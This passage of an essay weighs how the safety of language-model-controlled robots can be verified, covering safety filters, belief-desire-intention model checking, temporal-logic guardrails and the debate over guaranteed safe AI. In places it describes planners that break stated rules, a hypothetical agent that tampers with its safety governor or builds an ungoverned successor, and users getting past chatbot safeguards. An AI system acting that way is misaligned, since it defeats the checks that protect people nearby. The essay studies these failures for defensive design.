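Only 60% of the constraints that GPT-4o listed were correct. At that rate, it would write about 33 constraints to cover the kitchen's 20 hazards, and 13 of them would be unnecessary. The unnecessary constraints are safe in themselves, but they make the robot take detours and refuse harmless tasks, which gives its owner a reason to switch the filter off.

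Suppose that once an hour, only a semantic constraint can prevent a household robot from injuring someone. If the language model misses 1% of these constraints, and the robot causes an injury in one in ten of those cases, the rate is 10⁻³ injuries per hour. Performance level d allows the hardware at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. For the injury rate to match that limit, the model could miss only one constraint in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test cases without a miss.

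One in ten may also be too optimistic. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* depicts semantic, physical and operational safety as layers that can each stop a hazard from becoming an accident. That works when the layers fail for different reasons. If the same language model plans the task and writes the constraints, a gap in what it has learned affects both. A model that hasn't learned that a spray can may explode on a stove could leave out the constraint and then propose putting the can there. In that case q is close to 1, and the collision filter won't help because the robot can set the can down gently. Repeating the question and taking a majority vote won't help either, since the model will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

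*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, concludes that setting a controller's parameters through natural language gives up the formal guarantees of classical predictive control. This is slightly too pessimistic for Brunke and colleagues' filter, which keeps the guarantee of staying outside the column above the laptop but loses the guarantee that every object that needs a column has one.

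### Newer models and harder tests

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models have more of this knowledge. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that draws on injury reports from American hospitals. When the models read a description of a scene and chose the most likely injury from four options, the best three averaged 92.3%. Two of those three were less accurate with videos, Claude Opus 4.1 by 27 percentage points and GPT-5 by 40.

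Another part of the benchmark gives the model a rule about the robot's own body, such as a limit of 10 kg per arm, and asks it to point to objects in an image that it may lift. A limit like this could keep a planner from choosing a load that invalidates a braking distance. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on just 200 examples, a robotics model broke it less often than any of them, so lack of training probably explains some of the failures.

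Tabbara and colleagues' 2026 tests are closer to what a filter needs. They showed eleven vision-language models images from a robot's cameras and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of 250 failures, and GPT-5.5 detected 52.8%. Two models detected none. If a designer used the best model's answers to define the failure set, even a flawless filter would treat about 44% of these failures as safe.

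The models available at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these and may well do better. Google DeepMind has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. According to the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a human when it should. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, considers that test necessary but not sufficient. In its July 2026 documentation for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) still tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work.

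Models do much better on tests of naming hazards in text than on tests of spotting them in images. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest using a language model to propose constraints in words before the robot starts, so that a person can check them, rather than to judge each camera image while the robot moves.

### Approving actions instead of forbidding them

A person can't check every possible constraint. Brunke and colleagues also ran their filter in a scene with 17 objects, and with 12 spatial relations that makes 204 possible constraints for each thing the arm might hold. It would be easier for a designer to reverse the default and allow a cup of water to pass only over bare table and floor, instead of listing everything it must not pass over. The robot would then go around a laptop, and also around any gadget that nobody had thought to list.

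This is the semantic version of treating space as occupied until the sensors confirm it is empty. The robot takes longer routes, and in a cluttered kitchen it might find no route at all. The method also doesn't help if the software mistakes a closed laptop for bare table. But engineers can measure how often that happens by testing the software with many objects on many tables, which is much easier than checking whether a list of hazards is complete.

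## Can the choice of goals and intentions be verified?

A motion filter works the same way whatever the goal, so it doesn't stop a robot from deciding to leave a laundry basket on the stairs. To catch that mistake, engineers have to check the decision itself. This is easiest when the planner is a program that stores its goals and reasons in a form a computer can read, and researchers were verifying such programs well before language models began to control robots.

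### Programs with explicit beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention program keeps three lists. Its beliefs are its current, possibly wrong, information about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals. Its intentions are the goals it is now pursuing, each with a selected plan. The names come from psychology, but the lists are ordinary data in the computer's memory.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify decision programs with a model checker, which tries every possible run of a program and reports any that breaks a stated property. Their model checker runs the program's real code instead of a simplified model of it. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that this check doesn't slow the robot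 down, because it happens before the robot goes to work.

The check leaves out the physics. A robot can be in infinitely many positions, but the decision program receives only a limited set of messages, such as "person ahead" or "at the speed limit". The model checker supplies every combination of these messages each time the program acts. In a test with a car, these combinations included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time.

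Leaving out the physics also changes the property. An ordinary safety proof shows that nothing bad ever happens, written

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues instead prove

□ B ¬bad

where B means "the program believes". They argue that the most important thing to verify about a complex decision program is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

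### One property, step by step

Suppose the example robot has to cross an aisle, and its designer wants to prove that if it believes a person is in the path, it never intends to proceed:

□ (B person_in_path → ¬I proceed)

Here I means "the program intends". It is true when "proceed" is one of the program's goals and the program has selected a plan for it. The robot has one such plan, which is to drive if it has the goal of proceeding and doesn't believe a person is in the path.

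The model checker starts with the goal in place and tries both possible sensor messages. If the sensors report a person, the plan's condition fails and the robot forms no intention. If they report nobody, the robot selects the plan and starts to drive. The model checker then tries both messages again. If the sensors now report a person, the robot believes a person is present but keeps its intention, because the plan's condition applied only when the robot selected the plan. The property therefore fails after two steps.

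The designer can fix this with a second plan that drops the goal and brakes when a person appears. Until that plan runs, the robot may still briefly have both the goal and the belief that someone is in the way. So it is often more practical to state the property in terms of actions, for example that the robot never starts to drive while it believes someone is in the way.

A more serious problem is that a robot with broken sensors satisfies the original property perfectly, because it never believes that anyone is there. The designer can avoid this by reversing the default:

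□ (I proceed → B path_clear)

When the robot has no information either way, the first property lets it proceed and the second doesn't. This is the same choice as treating space the sensors haven't checked as free or as occupied.

### Satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues applied their method to software for satellites that fly in formation. They hadn't written this software with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on hardware. Each satellite has three thrusters, and each thruster has a spare fuel line that the program can switch to after a leak.

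When no failures were possible, the model checker proved in 10 seconds, using 33 states, that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, assuming that it receives a route when it requests one and that following the route works. When any of the three thrusters could break, the check took 16,609 states and 1 hour 19 minutes on a laptop. Proving that the satellite would recover from every repairable break was too large a problem with all three thrusters, but the model checker proved it for one thruster in about 7 minutes, using 2,890 states.

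A newer computer would be faster, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of messages. Ten yes-or-no messages can arrive in 1,024 combinations at each step, and twenty in more than a million.

The check found that the program had no suitable response if a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. Simulation and testing had missed both cases, which is good evidence that the method is worth the effort.

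In another case study, Dennis and colleagues combined a check of decisions with a proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars keeping a certain distance don't collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a driving program that also aims for the speed limit and follows British rules on overtaking, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If that belief is always correct, the two results together rule out a collision.

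For a robot with a motion filter, this property adds little, because the filter already blocks the movement. Checking decisions is more useful for harms that the filter doesn't cover. For example, a designer could prove that the robot puts down a basket only where it believes nobody walks.

### Are good intentions enough?

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that such proofs leave out the hard part. He imagines a robot component that can output only "good" or "bad" and always outputs "good". Its developers can easily prove that it always makes the right choice, but the proof is worthless because the rest of the robot determines what happens.

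Jilk accepts that the layered designs of Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues are not as empty as this, but he argues that their proofs also cover only intentions, not the actions that follow from them. Whether an intention leads to the intended action depends on the meanings of the program's symbols, its model of the world, its plans, and whether it follows those plans. Any of these can be wrong while the proof remains valid.

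One of his examples is a robot with the rule "never kill a human". Even if it recognises humans perfectly, its designers still have to define killing. A list of methods and weapons will never be complete, and a general rule against causing a death would require them to define "cause".

In the aisle, too, "person" depends on the cameras, "path" on the map and on whatever the robot is carrying, and "proceed" on the motors. The Cruise car would have satisfied the rule "if it believes a person is underneath, it never intends to move", because it did not believe anyone was underneath.

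Dennis and colleagues write that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, not its external effects. To prove anything about those effects, they add explicit assumptions. In one example, they prove that a rescue robot on a grid of nine squares will eventually find a trapped person, provided that its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

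A proof about decisions is limited but useful. We expect a human driver to respond properly to what they can see, and we test their eyesight separately. Similarly, an engineer can verify the decisions, test the sensors and prove the braking distance, then work out what follows from all three. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) takes this approach with an inspection robot, where the decision program is one component with its own contract.

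Explicit beliefs also help after an accident, because an investigator can see whether the robot believed something false or made a bad choice based on true beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues propose letting an inspector ask a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The rover would try out the instruction internally and report which rule blocked it. They haven't built this system yet.

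Jilk also proved that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it follows a given set of rules, but he concedes that checks like these can help in a narrow, regulated domain. A warehouse aisle seems to qualify because its designers can list most of what the robot will meet there, which is much harder to do for a home. His objection is strongest when a proof about intentions is the only evidence that a robot is safe.

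### Planners with no beliefs to inspect

A language model has billions of numerical weights and no list of intentions. Nobody can identify the weights that mean "proceed". An engineer could ask the model what it intends, but the answer is more text, which may not match what the robot does.

In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control a robot arm by writing programs. When told not to touch an obstacle, the agent identified it correctly and restated the rule in its reasoning, but usually hit it anyway. On the simulated household tasks of SafeLIBERO, an agent using GPT-6 Astra disturbed the obstacle in about 66% of episodes. The researchers then added tools for choosing a safe grip and a separate program that rejects any route crossing the obstacle, which cut the rate to 8% and raised task success from 50% to 81%.

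Models also sometimes reach a valid plan, keep reasoning, and replace it with a bad one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found this in *SafeInferCom* by pausing a model during its reasoning, having it write out its plan so far, and checking that plan with a formal verifier. Their system stops the model as soon as a plan passes.

Both results suggest checking the plans a language model produces, regardless of its stated intentions. A plan is a list of actions, which a program can compare with a list of rules.

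### Rules in temporal logic

Many rules concern the order of events, such as "once the stove is on, don't leave the kitchen until it is off". Linear temporal logic can express this:

□ (stove_on → (¬leave_kitchen U stove_off))

The symbol U means "until". It requires the stove to go off eventually, and forbids leaving the kitchen before then. A checking program steps through the plan and remembers whether the stove is on:

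| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn stove on, stir, turn stove off, leave | passes |
| Turn stove on, leave, return, turn stove off | fails at the second step |
| Turn stove on, stir, finish | fails because the stove stays on |

The check is exact and takes almost no time. The difficulty is getting the right formula. Suppose a language model translates the rule as

□ (stove_on → ◇ stove_off)

where ◇ means "at some later moment". This is a valid formula and looks similar, but it only requires the robot to turn the stove off at some point. The second plan would now pass, with the stove burning in an empty kitchen.

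RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), relies on a separate language model, which its designers treat as trusted, to translate general safety rules into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings. A program then checks the planner's proposed actions against these formulas. Keeping the planner out of the translation protects the check if the planner is faulty or manipulated.

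RoboGuard doesn't protect against a mistake by the trusted model. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested it on long instructions with a dangerous request hidden among harmless ones. In one case, RoboGuard let the robot leave an oven on with the door open. The paper reports that the formulas for such tasks can be incomplete or wrong.

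*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which screens each natural-language command before the planner sees it. Its criteria are based on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a safety standard for assessing the risks of machines. Each approved task gets a contract, which according to *ADF-EA* (2026) contains conditions for starting, conditions that must hold throughout, and conditions for aborting. SafeGate checks these conditions before and after each action and halts the robot if it breaks one.

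In tests on 230 tasks chosen by experts, SafeGate reduced the number of unsafe or defective commands that got through. But 230 tasks can't cover everything people might say to a household robot. Halting also isn't always safe, as in the earlier example of an arm that stops while pouring from a kettle.

A survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A wrong translation usually still has valid syntax, so the verifier accepts it and the user gets false assurance.

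These figures come from one benchmark, and describing a whole planning problem is harder than translating one safety rule. Newer models probably do better. Taheri and colleagues describe another system, SELP, which samples several translations and keeps the one that matches most of the others. This removes random slips, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. For a fixed set of rules, it seems better to have a person check the formulas once before the robot starts work.

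*SafeInferCom* avoids the translation by assuming that someone has supplied a correct formal description of the task. Its validity guarantee explicitly excludes errors or omissions in that description and failures of perception or movement.

### Checking the goal before the plan

Checking a plan finds a bad goal only after the planner has worked out how to reach it. RuleGraph, the method that Taheri and colleagues introduce, checks the goal first. It works as follows:

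1. A language model turns six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone and keeping exits clear, into specific rules for the objects in the room.
2. It splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as putting a tea towel on the hob and then turning the hob on, and removes as few as it can to break the combination.
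3. It writes a goal that contains only the legitimate parts.
4. It considers the state the world would be in if the robot achieved this goal. If that state is harmful, the robot refuses without planning anything.
5. Otherwise it plans for each rule separately, then merges the plans until one satisfies them all.

In one example, a person asks the robot to tidy a living room, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph removes the bottle instruction from the goal and has the robot do the rest.

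Taheri and colleagues tested this on instructions designed to make a robot do harm, and none of the instructions succeeded. The robot also completed the legitimate parts of 83.5% of 97 long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe requests. That is a good result, but zero failures in 97 instructions is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

An ordinary program checks whether each action is possible, for example whether the robot's hands are free, but a language model judges whether goals and plans are safe, so the result isn't a proof. As a sensible precaution, the judging model isn't given the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict.

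If both the goal and the harm were written as formulas, the program could check the goal formally by proving that every state that satisfies it is harmless. For most goals, this proof would fail. For example, "the books are on the couch" can be true while the stove is on or a knife is lying on the floor. The designer would have to add conditions to the goal that rule out all such hazards, or also check what else the plan changes.

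A planner that chooses its own goals also changes them during the day. Its first goal, carrying the laundry upstairs, was harmless, and it only later replaced that goal with leaving the basket on a step. The goal check would therefore have to run every time the planner revises its goal, not only when a person gives an instruction.

### A theorem for any planner

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about symbolic actions that, like the guarantee of a motion filter, holds for any planner. In the paper, a language model plans for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed base on the Moon. Most of the rover's actions are reversible. The two exceptions are removing a module from a unit that is still powered, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks the cargo in place.

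Between the planner and the rover is an executor, a small program that records every relevant fact as true, false or undecided. Only measurements can change this record. The planner's claims have no effect on it, and neither does the base's inventory list, which may be out of date. The executor then applies two rules:

- **Reversible actions:** the rover may act unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false.
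- **Irreversible actions:** the rover may act only if it knows that every precondition is true.

If the planner proposes an irreversible action and some of its preconditions are undecided, the executor finds the set of measurements that would settle them using the fewest resources. If no available measurement can do so in time, the rover stops and reports which action it couldn't take.

The theorem states that every irreversible action the rover carries out has true preconditions at that moment, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It depends on these assumptions:

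- The facts the rover starts with are true.
- An action changes only the facts that its description lists as effects, and taking a measurement changes nothing.
- Other facts change only through the rover's actions, apart from a listed set, such as circuit breakers. The rover rereads these immediately before each action, and they don't change between the reading and the action.
- A conclusive measurement is always correct. An inconclusive one leaves the fact undecided.

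The proof is again by induction. The record starts with no false facts, and measurements add only true ones. After an action, the executor updates the listed effects from measurements, and nothing else has changed. The record therefore never contains a false fact, so every precondition it lists as true is true.

### What the lunar tests add

In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the rover never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, as the theorem predicts. Under a more permissive rule, which let the rover take any action whose preconditions it didn't know to be false, about 7% of trials included a hazardous action. In most of these trials, the false precondition had never been checked.

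The difference was even greater when the rover needed permission from Earth to remove a module. In all but one of 28,000 trials of one repair, the permissive rover removed the module before the reply arrived. Earth would have refused about half of those requests. With the stricter rule, the rover always waited for the reply.

The language model needed this protection, because over 58 runs in a more detailed simulation it proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times without prompting. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the executor held back all 23. The delay was usually small, often just the 5.7 s needed for one reading. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rover that had to verify every precondition of every action.

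Real measurements are sometimes wrong, which violates the last assumption. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were false. When Huang and colleagues added errors to the simpler trials, they found no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, at least when the errors are independent, as they were in these trials.

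An action classed as reversible can turn out to be irreversible. The model treats picking up an object as reversible, but the rover dropped things in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or put down an item, and it could not retrieve anything from the ground. These drops ended some missions on the Moon, and a kitchen robot that dropped a pan of hot oil could injure someone.

### Using the theorem near people

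The theorem could cover some of the decisions that a motion filter misses. Suppose a robot is helping someone out of an armchair. The designer could classify letting go as irreversible and require the robot to confirm, before letting go, that the person is either standing steadily or sitting down. The robot would then hold on until it had confirmed this, even if the planner repeatedly proposed letting go to start another job.

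However, the assumption that facts rarely change on their own holds better in an empty base than in a home. During a 5.7 s reading, a person can walk 9 m. Immediately before each action, the robot would have to recheck anything a person could alter, and the person might still sit down or step away between the check and the action. Waiting for a measurement can also be harmful when the person is halfway out of a chair.

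The designer also has to list the right preconditions. The lunar rover hands over cargo only if it has identified the item and the destination is free. A kitchen robot with only these two conditions would still hand a child a metal bowl to put in the microwave.

The methods differ in what they check and in where an unproved step from words or images to symbols enters:

| Method | What it checks | What it establishes | Where the unproved step enters |
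|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking of a belief-desire-intention program | decisions | The program obeys the property for every combination of messages in the check | sensor data to beliefs |
| RoboGuard | plan | The plan satisfies the formulas | rules and surroundings to formulas |
| SafeGate | command, plan and actions | The checked steps satisfy the task's contract | command to contract, sensor data to facts |
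| RuleGraph | goal and plan | Each action is possible in the robot's symbolic model; safety is a language model's judgment | instruction to goal and rules, and the judgment itself |
| Lunar executor | irreversible actions | Every listed precondition is true, for any planner | sensor data to facts |

For a general household robot, the step from images to facts is probably the hardest to make reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 vision-language systems that judge from images whether a robot's action succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its error rates for successes and failures averaged 23%. That is about 30 times the lunar rover's error rate and more than twice the highest rate in Huang and colleagues' trials.

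The rover did better partly because everything it handles has a machine-readable label. Warehouses already label most of their goods, so a robot there could verify what it is holding by reading a code. Few people would label everything in their kitchen, and no label shows whether a person is steady on their feet.

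## What can no proof about such a robot establish?

Better cameras and more labels would make the step from images to facts more reliable, but three limits would remain even with perfect sensors. No program can decide, for every possible planner, whether it will always obey a given rule. No proof can show that a real robot matches the model in the proof, or that the rule covers everything people would call harm.

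The limit on checking planners sounds the most serious, because it is a mathematical theorem, but it causes the least trouble for robots.

### Planners that no program can check

Suppose a planner works on a puzzle in the background and swings the arm at the nearest person if it ever finds a solution. The planner is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. A program that could tell safe planners from unsafe ones could therefore predict which computations finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every computation.

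*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every practical test, but nobody could certify it.

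Jilk proved a similar result for agents in general. In his model, an agent alternates between taking an action and receiving a sensor reading, and a rule is a set of permitted histories. He applies Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Some programs always obey the rule and others don't, so no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary agent always obeys it.

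Jilk's conditions are slightly too weak, because they allow rules that no program can obey. One example is "always guess the next sensor reading correctly", since the agent has to guess before it sees the reading. Checking whether a program obeys that rule is trivial, because the answer is always no. The theorem does hold for any rule that some programs obey and others break, which includes every rule worth checking.

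### Robots that no program can check

The same difficulty arises with a robot's movements. A hybrid automaton describes a machine with a limited number of modes, such as driving and braking. Each mode has rules for how quantities like speed and distance change, and other rules determine when the machine switches modes. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues investigated when a program can always determine whether such a machine can reach a given set of states, such as the failure set, in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998).

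"What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?" covers machines in which every quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range. In one example, the water in a tank rises at 1 to 3 cm/s or falls at 2 to 4 cm/s, depending on a valve. The paper gives an algorithm that always determines whether such a machine can reach a given state, provided the machine never compares quantities that have different ranges and resets a quantity whenever its range changes. If either restriction is dropped, no algorithm works for the whole class. Even adding one stopwatch, which can pause and resume, to a machine with ordinary clocks makes the problem undecidable.

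The proof shows that such a machine can act as a computer. Two counters that a program can raise, lower and test for zero are enough to carry out any computation, and a clock can store a counter, for instance by representing n as 1/2ⁿ seconds. Predicting which states the machine reaches would then mean predicting whether the computation finishes, which no program can do in every case. Storing the number 50 this way takes a precision of about 10⁻¹⁵ s, which no robot's clock has. But verification programs work on the idealised model, so the limit still applies to them. Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models.

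"Impossible" here means that no single program can handle every member of the class. The example robot falls outside the restrictions because the gap to a person can shrink at up to 2.6 m/s while the robot drives and up to 1.6 m/s once it has stopped, and nothing resets the gap in between. Mitsch and colleagues still proved a controller of this kind safe, because they only needed an argument for that one design.

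### Ways around undecidability

A verification program can also avoid undecidability by sometimes returning "unknown". For example, if an over-approximation overlaps the failure set, the overlap doesn't prove whether the robot arm could fail, so the arm brakes. Undecidability therefore makes the arm stop unnecessarily at times, but it doesn't cause a collision.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a reliable verifier has to output "don't know" even in some cases where people know the answer. Suppose a program runs the verifier to check whether the program itself will finish, then runs forever if the output is "yes" and stops otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a verifier that never makes false claims must output "don't know". The program therefore finishes, and anyone who trusts the verifier can prove it. This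 limits what a trusted system can do, but it has very little effect on a robot that brakes when it can't verify that moving is safe.

The most useful way around the theorem is to check actions instead of planners. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", essentially a safety filter, that receives the agent's history and its next proposed action. If the action obeys the rule, the governor lets it through, and if not, it substitutes one that does. It would let the planner in the first example work on its puzzle forever, but would block the swing if the planner ever proposed it.

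Engineers have to verify the governor only once, even if the planner keeps learning. But Jilk notes that they have to update the rule whenever the sensors or motors change, and that the rule must forbid tampering with the governor. An arm that can reach the cable of its own safety controller needs such a rule, though it would be better to move the cable out of reach. The agent could also build a successor without a governor, and a household robot might do the equivalent by reprogramming a vacuum cleaner.

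Real computers have limited memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. A planner with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so after that many steps without a violation it must have repeated a state and will never break the rule. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some planners, any checker that is always right needs about 2^m steps. For 100 bits at a billion steps per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

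Such planners are rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the programs whose status could be settled, running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Short random programs aren't much like a language model, but the result suggests that the hard cases mostly come from planners written to defeat the checker. This is another reason to check an untrusted planner's actions rather than its code.

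The wording of a rule also affects whether watching a robot can confirm that it complies. Watching can show that a robot has broken the rule "never hit a person", but not that it never will. "Test the brakes before the first movement" is easier to confirm, because a short record shows whether the robot did so, and nothing it does later can change the answer. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules in this second form where possible.

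### Does the robot match its model?

A brake test also provides evidence that a proof cannot. The proof for the example robot assumes that its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s² or more. An engineer could derive this figure from the friction of the brake pads and the force that presses them together, but would then have to measure those, and any further derivation would also depend on measurements.

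Those measurements go out of date. Suppose the brakes deliver 2.1 m/s² when the robot is new and lose 1% of their force each month. After five months they deliver slightly less than 2 m/s², and after two years the robot needs a gap of 1.58 m instead of 1.36 m. The proof is still valid, but it assumes better brakes than the robot now has. Run-time monitors can catch some of these changes, though sometimes only after the assumption has failed.

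Jilk argues that predicting the consequences of a robot's actions would require a complete model of the world. He says that physics is incomplete and that small errors can grow until long-range predictions are useless. Models of how people think and behave are much worse than physical models.

A proof often needs only a bound on motion, so being unable to predict the motion exactly is less of a problem than it seems. For example, suppose a weight on a spring has no motor and nothing else pushing it. If the spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and the total energy is 1 J, conservation of energy ensures that the weight never moves more than 10 cm from its resting position. Proving this doesn't require simulating the motion. The limit on a person's walking speed similarly bounds how far they can go in a given time, even if their path can't be predicted.

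Such bounds work only for narrow questions. We can measure how fast people walk and use a figure such as 1.6 m/s, but we have no similar figure for what a person will do with a metal bowl that the robot hands them.

A proof also can't show a buyer that it applies to the robot they received, because the supplier may have changed a motor or updated the software since the proof was done. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* that anyone who didn't carry out the verification needs a good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. Inspections and signed software help, but they are evidence about the machine and not part of the proof.

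### Does the rule cover all harm?

Even if the robot matched its model perfectly, the rule could still be wrong. Pérez-Acle's theorems treat the forbidden action as a specified event and don't establish whether it is harmful. Collision proofs also take their rule as given, and that rule doesn't mention laundry baskets.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. That seems right for harm in general, because people disagree about what counts as harm and new objects bring new ways of causing it. But an incomplete specification can still be exact about what it covers. A robot that obeys the rule "Never hit a hand with more than 0.49 J" is much safer to work beside, even though the rule leaves out most harms.

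*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about machines that maximise a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. It proves a lower bound on how much information the function must contain about what people really want if it is to be safe, and concludes that the amount can be prohibitive. But the proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that it is bad to spill boiling water on someone learns nothing about hot oil. Real harms have much more in common, so a designer can cover many of them with one rule. A safety filter is also easier to specify than a reward function, because it only has to forbid the worst outcomes and doesn't have to rank the rest.

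Young proposes enforcing verifiable limits physically, so that they hold whatever the software does. For example, a designer could gear an arm's motors so that, even if someone hacks the planner, the arm can't exceed 0.48 m/s, the speed calculated earlier for blunt contact with a hand. This seems well worth doing where a robot can do its job slowly. The designer must still choose the right limit, though, since 0.48 m/s is far too fast for an arm holding a knife.

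### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from robot arms to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safe AI system should have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
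- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, preferably with an over-approximation.

SARA shield, the filter that limits an arm's contact energy, already has this structure. The difference between such a filter and the full ambition lies mostly in how much the model and the specification have to cover:

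| Part | Gentle contact with an arm | No harm of any kind in a home |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How fast people move, how closely the arm follows commands, where a hand could get caught | How people walk, trip, eat, and respond to anything the robot does |
| Specification | An energy limit for each body part and tool | A definition of harm, and of what it means to cause it |
| Verifier | A check of each short step and the stop after it | No known method |

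Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling, but it also shows that a model can be very useful without a guarantee. Engineers don't fully trust their calculations, so they add safety margins and inspect bridges.

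Sceptics object that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail. They add that even with a good model, nobody could collect enough data about the state of the world to start the calculation. They also doubt that more capable AI would solve these problems in time, because the hard part is modelling the world, not finding the proof.

Supporters reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. They also point out that physics is well understood at everyday scales and that engineers have good models of materials, fluids and machines. Where nobody can predict whether something is harmful, supporters would permit only what a trusted body has approved, and enforce this with tamper-proof hardware.

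The replies are convincing about undecidability and much of engineering. The proposal for approval also makes sense for robots, and resembles a rule that a cup of water may be carried only over bare table. But whoever writes the list of approvals must then judge what is harmful. If they approve a metal bowl without thinking of the microwave, the hardware will enforce a list that contains their mistake.

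In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a similar complaint about the world model. He thinks the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why. He also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools.

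The size of the model matters little for a collision filter, because the filter doesn't use the planner's parameters. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will never command a robot to drive into someone. A filter moves the problem to whether the brakes deliver 2 m/s², which is worthwhile because a technician can measure that in an afternoon. For harm in general, though, Hatfield-Dodds seems right, because a world model of everything that could hurt someone is no easier to check than the robot itself.

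### Do such guarantees already exist?

Sceptics also claim that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of this kind, and that if such guarantees were practical, someone would have produced one by now because of their commercial value.

No proof can guarantee a robot's safety without assumptions about the world. The proofs by Thumm and colleagues and by Mitsch and colleagues both assume a top speed for people, and neither covers someone who moves faster.

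The claim is too strong if a guarantee can depend on stated, measurable assumptions. Thumm and colleagues ran their filter on a real arm. Ordinary factories use a simpler version whenever an engineer calculates how far from a robot a laser scanner must detect people.

Sceptics accept that proofs might cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. The robot proofs are not limited to short periods, since their guarantees last as long as the assumptions hold.

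The commercial argument still has some force. The most advanced methods are mostly still in laboratories. Existing guarantees also concern contact, which is unusually easy to define. They are good evidence that the framework works for narrow physical harms, but only weakly suggest that it will extend to a robot that chooses its own goals.

### Where the work stands in 2026

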